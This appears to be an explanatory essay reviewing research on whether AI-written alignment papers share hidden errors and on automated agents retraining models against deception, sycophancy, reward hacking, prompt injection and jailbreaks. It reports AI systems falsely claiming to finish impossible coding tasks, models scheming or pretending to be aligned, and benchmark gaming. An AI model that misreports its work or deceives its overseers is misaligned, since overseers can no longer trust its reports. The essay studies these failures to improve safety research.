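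The third step could be false. If one experiment could settle whether a model is scheming, there would be little to combine. An agent could also pick out the few papers that matter most, but then the assessment would depend on that choice.

### Where the links come from

Bowkis and colleagues attribute the links between papers to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Agents may share weights, training data and a reward model (the program that scored their work in training) with its biases. Human reviewers also share biases. The research may rely throughout on one method or one theory of how AI systems behave.

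Some links between papers' errors are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique to examine a model's internal activity. Others don't show up even when someone compares every pair of papers. Suppose we flip two fair coins. Paper 1 is wrong if the first coin lands heads, paper 2 is wrong if the second does, and paper 3 is wrong if the coins differ. Any two of these papers look independent, but the number of wrong papers is always zero or two, so the majority is wrong three times out of four. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out may fail at once.

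Human scientists also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be worse for five reasons:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the judges miss.
- Some mistakes won't resemble human ones. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py, which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
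- Copies of one model have more in common than separate people do.
- Agents can write far more papers, which creates more possible links and leaves reviewers less time for each.
- Solutions for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

None of these reasons is backed by a measured comparison of human and AI research, and the fifth is a prediction. The third has the most support, since even models from different companies tend to make the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues can support the first with examples of agents that misreport their work. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. However, people can still catch most errors like this fairly easily, and GPT-5.5 is no longer a leading model.

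### Ten papers that report "safe"

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of AI behaviour and each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. They don't give numbers, but an invented example shows how much the shared theory could matter.

Suppose each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One report of "safe" then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the papers are independent, ten such reports have a ratio of 3¹⁰, so they favour safety by about 59,000 to 1.

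Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and that in this case each paper reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whatever the truth. The probability of ten "safe" reports is then

- if the model is safe: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.3487
- if it is not: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.000005 + 0.034868 ≈ 0.03487

The ratio between them is about 10 to 1. For *n* papers it is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/3ⁿ)

More papers shrink the term 0.9/3ⁿ but leave the 0.1 untouched, so the ratio can't exceed 10.

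| Papers that all report "safe" | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance that their theory is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10.0 |
| 100 | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 10.0 |

A developer who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 1 in 59,050 if the papers are independent, and at 1 in 11 if they share a theory. With the shared theory, the third paper still helps a fair amount, but the last five add almost nothing.

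Complete agreement also makes the theory more doubtful. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, ten "safe" reports raise the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 18%, because studies that rely on a false theory report "safe" even when the model is unsafe.

### Letting a benchmark decide

The most direct reply comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. They note the argument that automated research is dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through, and reply that in their study an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a fix works.

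They studied ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks, and the agents kept trying for up to 48 hours. An attempt's score on one benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed:

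(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

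These are large improvements, and no human had to judge whether each attempt had worked. But somebody still had to decide that the benchmarks measure the right thing. If ten teams trained models on the same leaked text and then tested new methods on the leaked-test study's 1,000 questions, all ten papers could reach the same false conclusion, even if the answer key were correct.

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when all of a team's work depends on one benchmark. A team of agents worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is reading. Their method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark used to score it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

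The researchers then ran three teams on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer harmful requests, again giving each team only one benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on the other measures was close to zero. Some methods had taught the model to refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. The premise that a better score means a safer model was therefore often false for these benchmarks.

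### How far the fixes carried over

The main experiments had several safeguards against this. The agents had to improve on all of a failure's benchmarks at once, and they never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers also held back one benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The top method did better than the original model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks. For power seeking and privacy, however, the hidden benchmark was another part of one the agents had worked on, so it probably shared many of the same assumptions.

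Petri, an automated audit, tested the models in more varied situations. An AI auditor invents situations and talks to the model for up to five turns, trying to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge then scores the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The improvements also held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times as large.

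These are good reasons to think the fixes don't depend on the wording of particular questions. They are weaker evidence that the researchers defined the failures correctly, because they told the auditor to look for the behaviour that the benchmarks measure. The auditor and the judge were also the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the researchers defined deception too narrowly, the audit probably missed the same kinds of deception as the benchmarks.

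Higher benchmark scores didn't always go with better audits either. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking:

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods at the top made models little or no safer than methods in the middle did. On deception, the method near the bottom improved the model's benchmark results but made it worse in the audit. Chen and colleagues can't tell from so few audited methods whether safety stops improving past the middle or only improves more slowly.

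In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, this time with Petri as the target. The best attempt closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% for Anthropic's released model. Because Petri scores determined which attempt was best, they were no longer an independent check. The same was true of the second half of the groundwater modellers' data.

The study also supports the claim that pieces of AI-written research resemble one another. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, and for power seeking 95% did. In a separate test on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from. The proposals were more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. The agents read the same survey of earlier work and could see one another's results, so the shared model may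 not be the only cause of the similarity. The study also had no comparable group of human teams.

Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research without clear measures of success, which is the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A benchmark can replace human judgement about whether a fix worked, but people still have to judge what it leaves out.

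### Mapping what depends on what

One remedy is to draw the links between papers before combining them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a method from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system, such as a reactor's protection software, is safe enough to use. The method uses a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose nodes are uncertain statements and whose arrows show how their probabilities depend on each other.

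A network for the ten papers would have one node for whether the model is safe, one for whether the theory is true, and one for each paper's report, with arrows from the first two nodes to all ten reports. With the same probabilities, the network would give the ratio of 10 to 1, but it would give 59,000 to 1 if nobody thought to include the theory.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, worked through a smaller case in detail, the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument relied on 4,602 tests without a failure, and therefore on the oracle that judged the tests. The other relied on a proof that the system met its specification. The two arguments were linked because a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely.

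In one version of the example, each argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim. If the two doubts were independent, multiplying them would give 1.4%. The network gave 4.5%, so adding the second argument cut the doubt by more than half but left about three times as much as independence would imply.

A successful proof could lower confidence slightly. The model assumes that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, so a pass makes it a little more likely that the specification is wrong. If the oracle is very likely to be wrong whenever the specification is, the pass also makes the test results less trustworthy. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that this happens in real safety cases.

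Even this simplified model needed 12 numbers from an expert, and hundreds of linked papers would need far more. In *Assurance 2.0*, which Bowkis and colleagues cite for the method, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) recommend belief networks mainly for "what if" experiments and say that experts can seldom supply all the probabilities credibly. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed 12 ways to calculate confidence in a safety argument, five of them based on belief networks, and found that all 12 could give implausible results.

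Engineers can add up the doubts about every claim an argument needs, which is safe however the claims are related and avoids having to estimate the links between them. But ten claims with a 5% doubt each would then leave a doubt of up to 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this method for general use and instead choose a formula based on how the claims are related.

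There has been less work on AI itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. High confidence was hard to reach even though the paper treated the claims as independent. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that belief networks may help, but haven't tried them on a body of AI-written research.

### Choosing studies that can fail separately

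In the ten-paper example, a simpler remedy is to spend the next study's budget on work that doesn't rely on the shared theory. An eleventh paper based on that theory would add almost nothing, but an equally good independent paper would raise the likelihood ratio from 10 to 30. Even a weaker independent study with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise it to 20. Researchers could also test the theory itself. If testing reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would favour safety by nearly 100 to 1.

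Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar recommendation about techniques for making AI safe. They compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI ability or models that pretend to be aligned. Three techniques that fit easily into current training, including learning from human ratings, share five of the seven weaknesses. Having AI systems debate in front of a human judge shares only one weakness with adjusting a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining these two techniques, and argue that an unreliable technique can be more useful than a reliable one if it fails in different conditions.

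They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement, not on experiments. It is also inconsistent about one technique, iterated amplification. Their table lists no risk that AI systems will deceive people or collude under this technique, but their text says it may be prone to both. The comparison also covers only weaknesses that people have already thought of.

Chen and colleagues tried something close to this. They ran their agents again on two failures and accepted only proposals that an AI judge found surprising. On the benchmarks, the new methods did at least as well as the old ones. In the Petri audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. They did only one such run for each failure, so the results don't show whether novelty usually helps. An unusual method may rely on the same assumptions as the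 familiar ones, so it makes more sense to choose a study for the particular assumption it avoids than for its novelty.

Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could test how well such reviews work. One group would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another group, with help from agents, would try to find them. To test whether reviews catch errors in shared premises, the first group would have to build the same false assumption into many papers.
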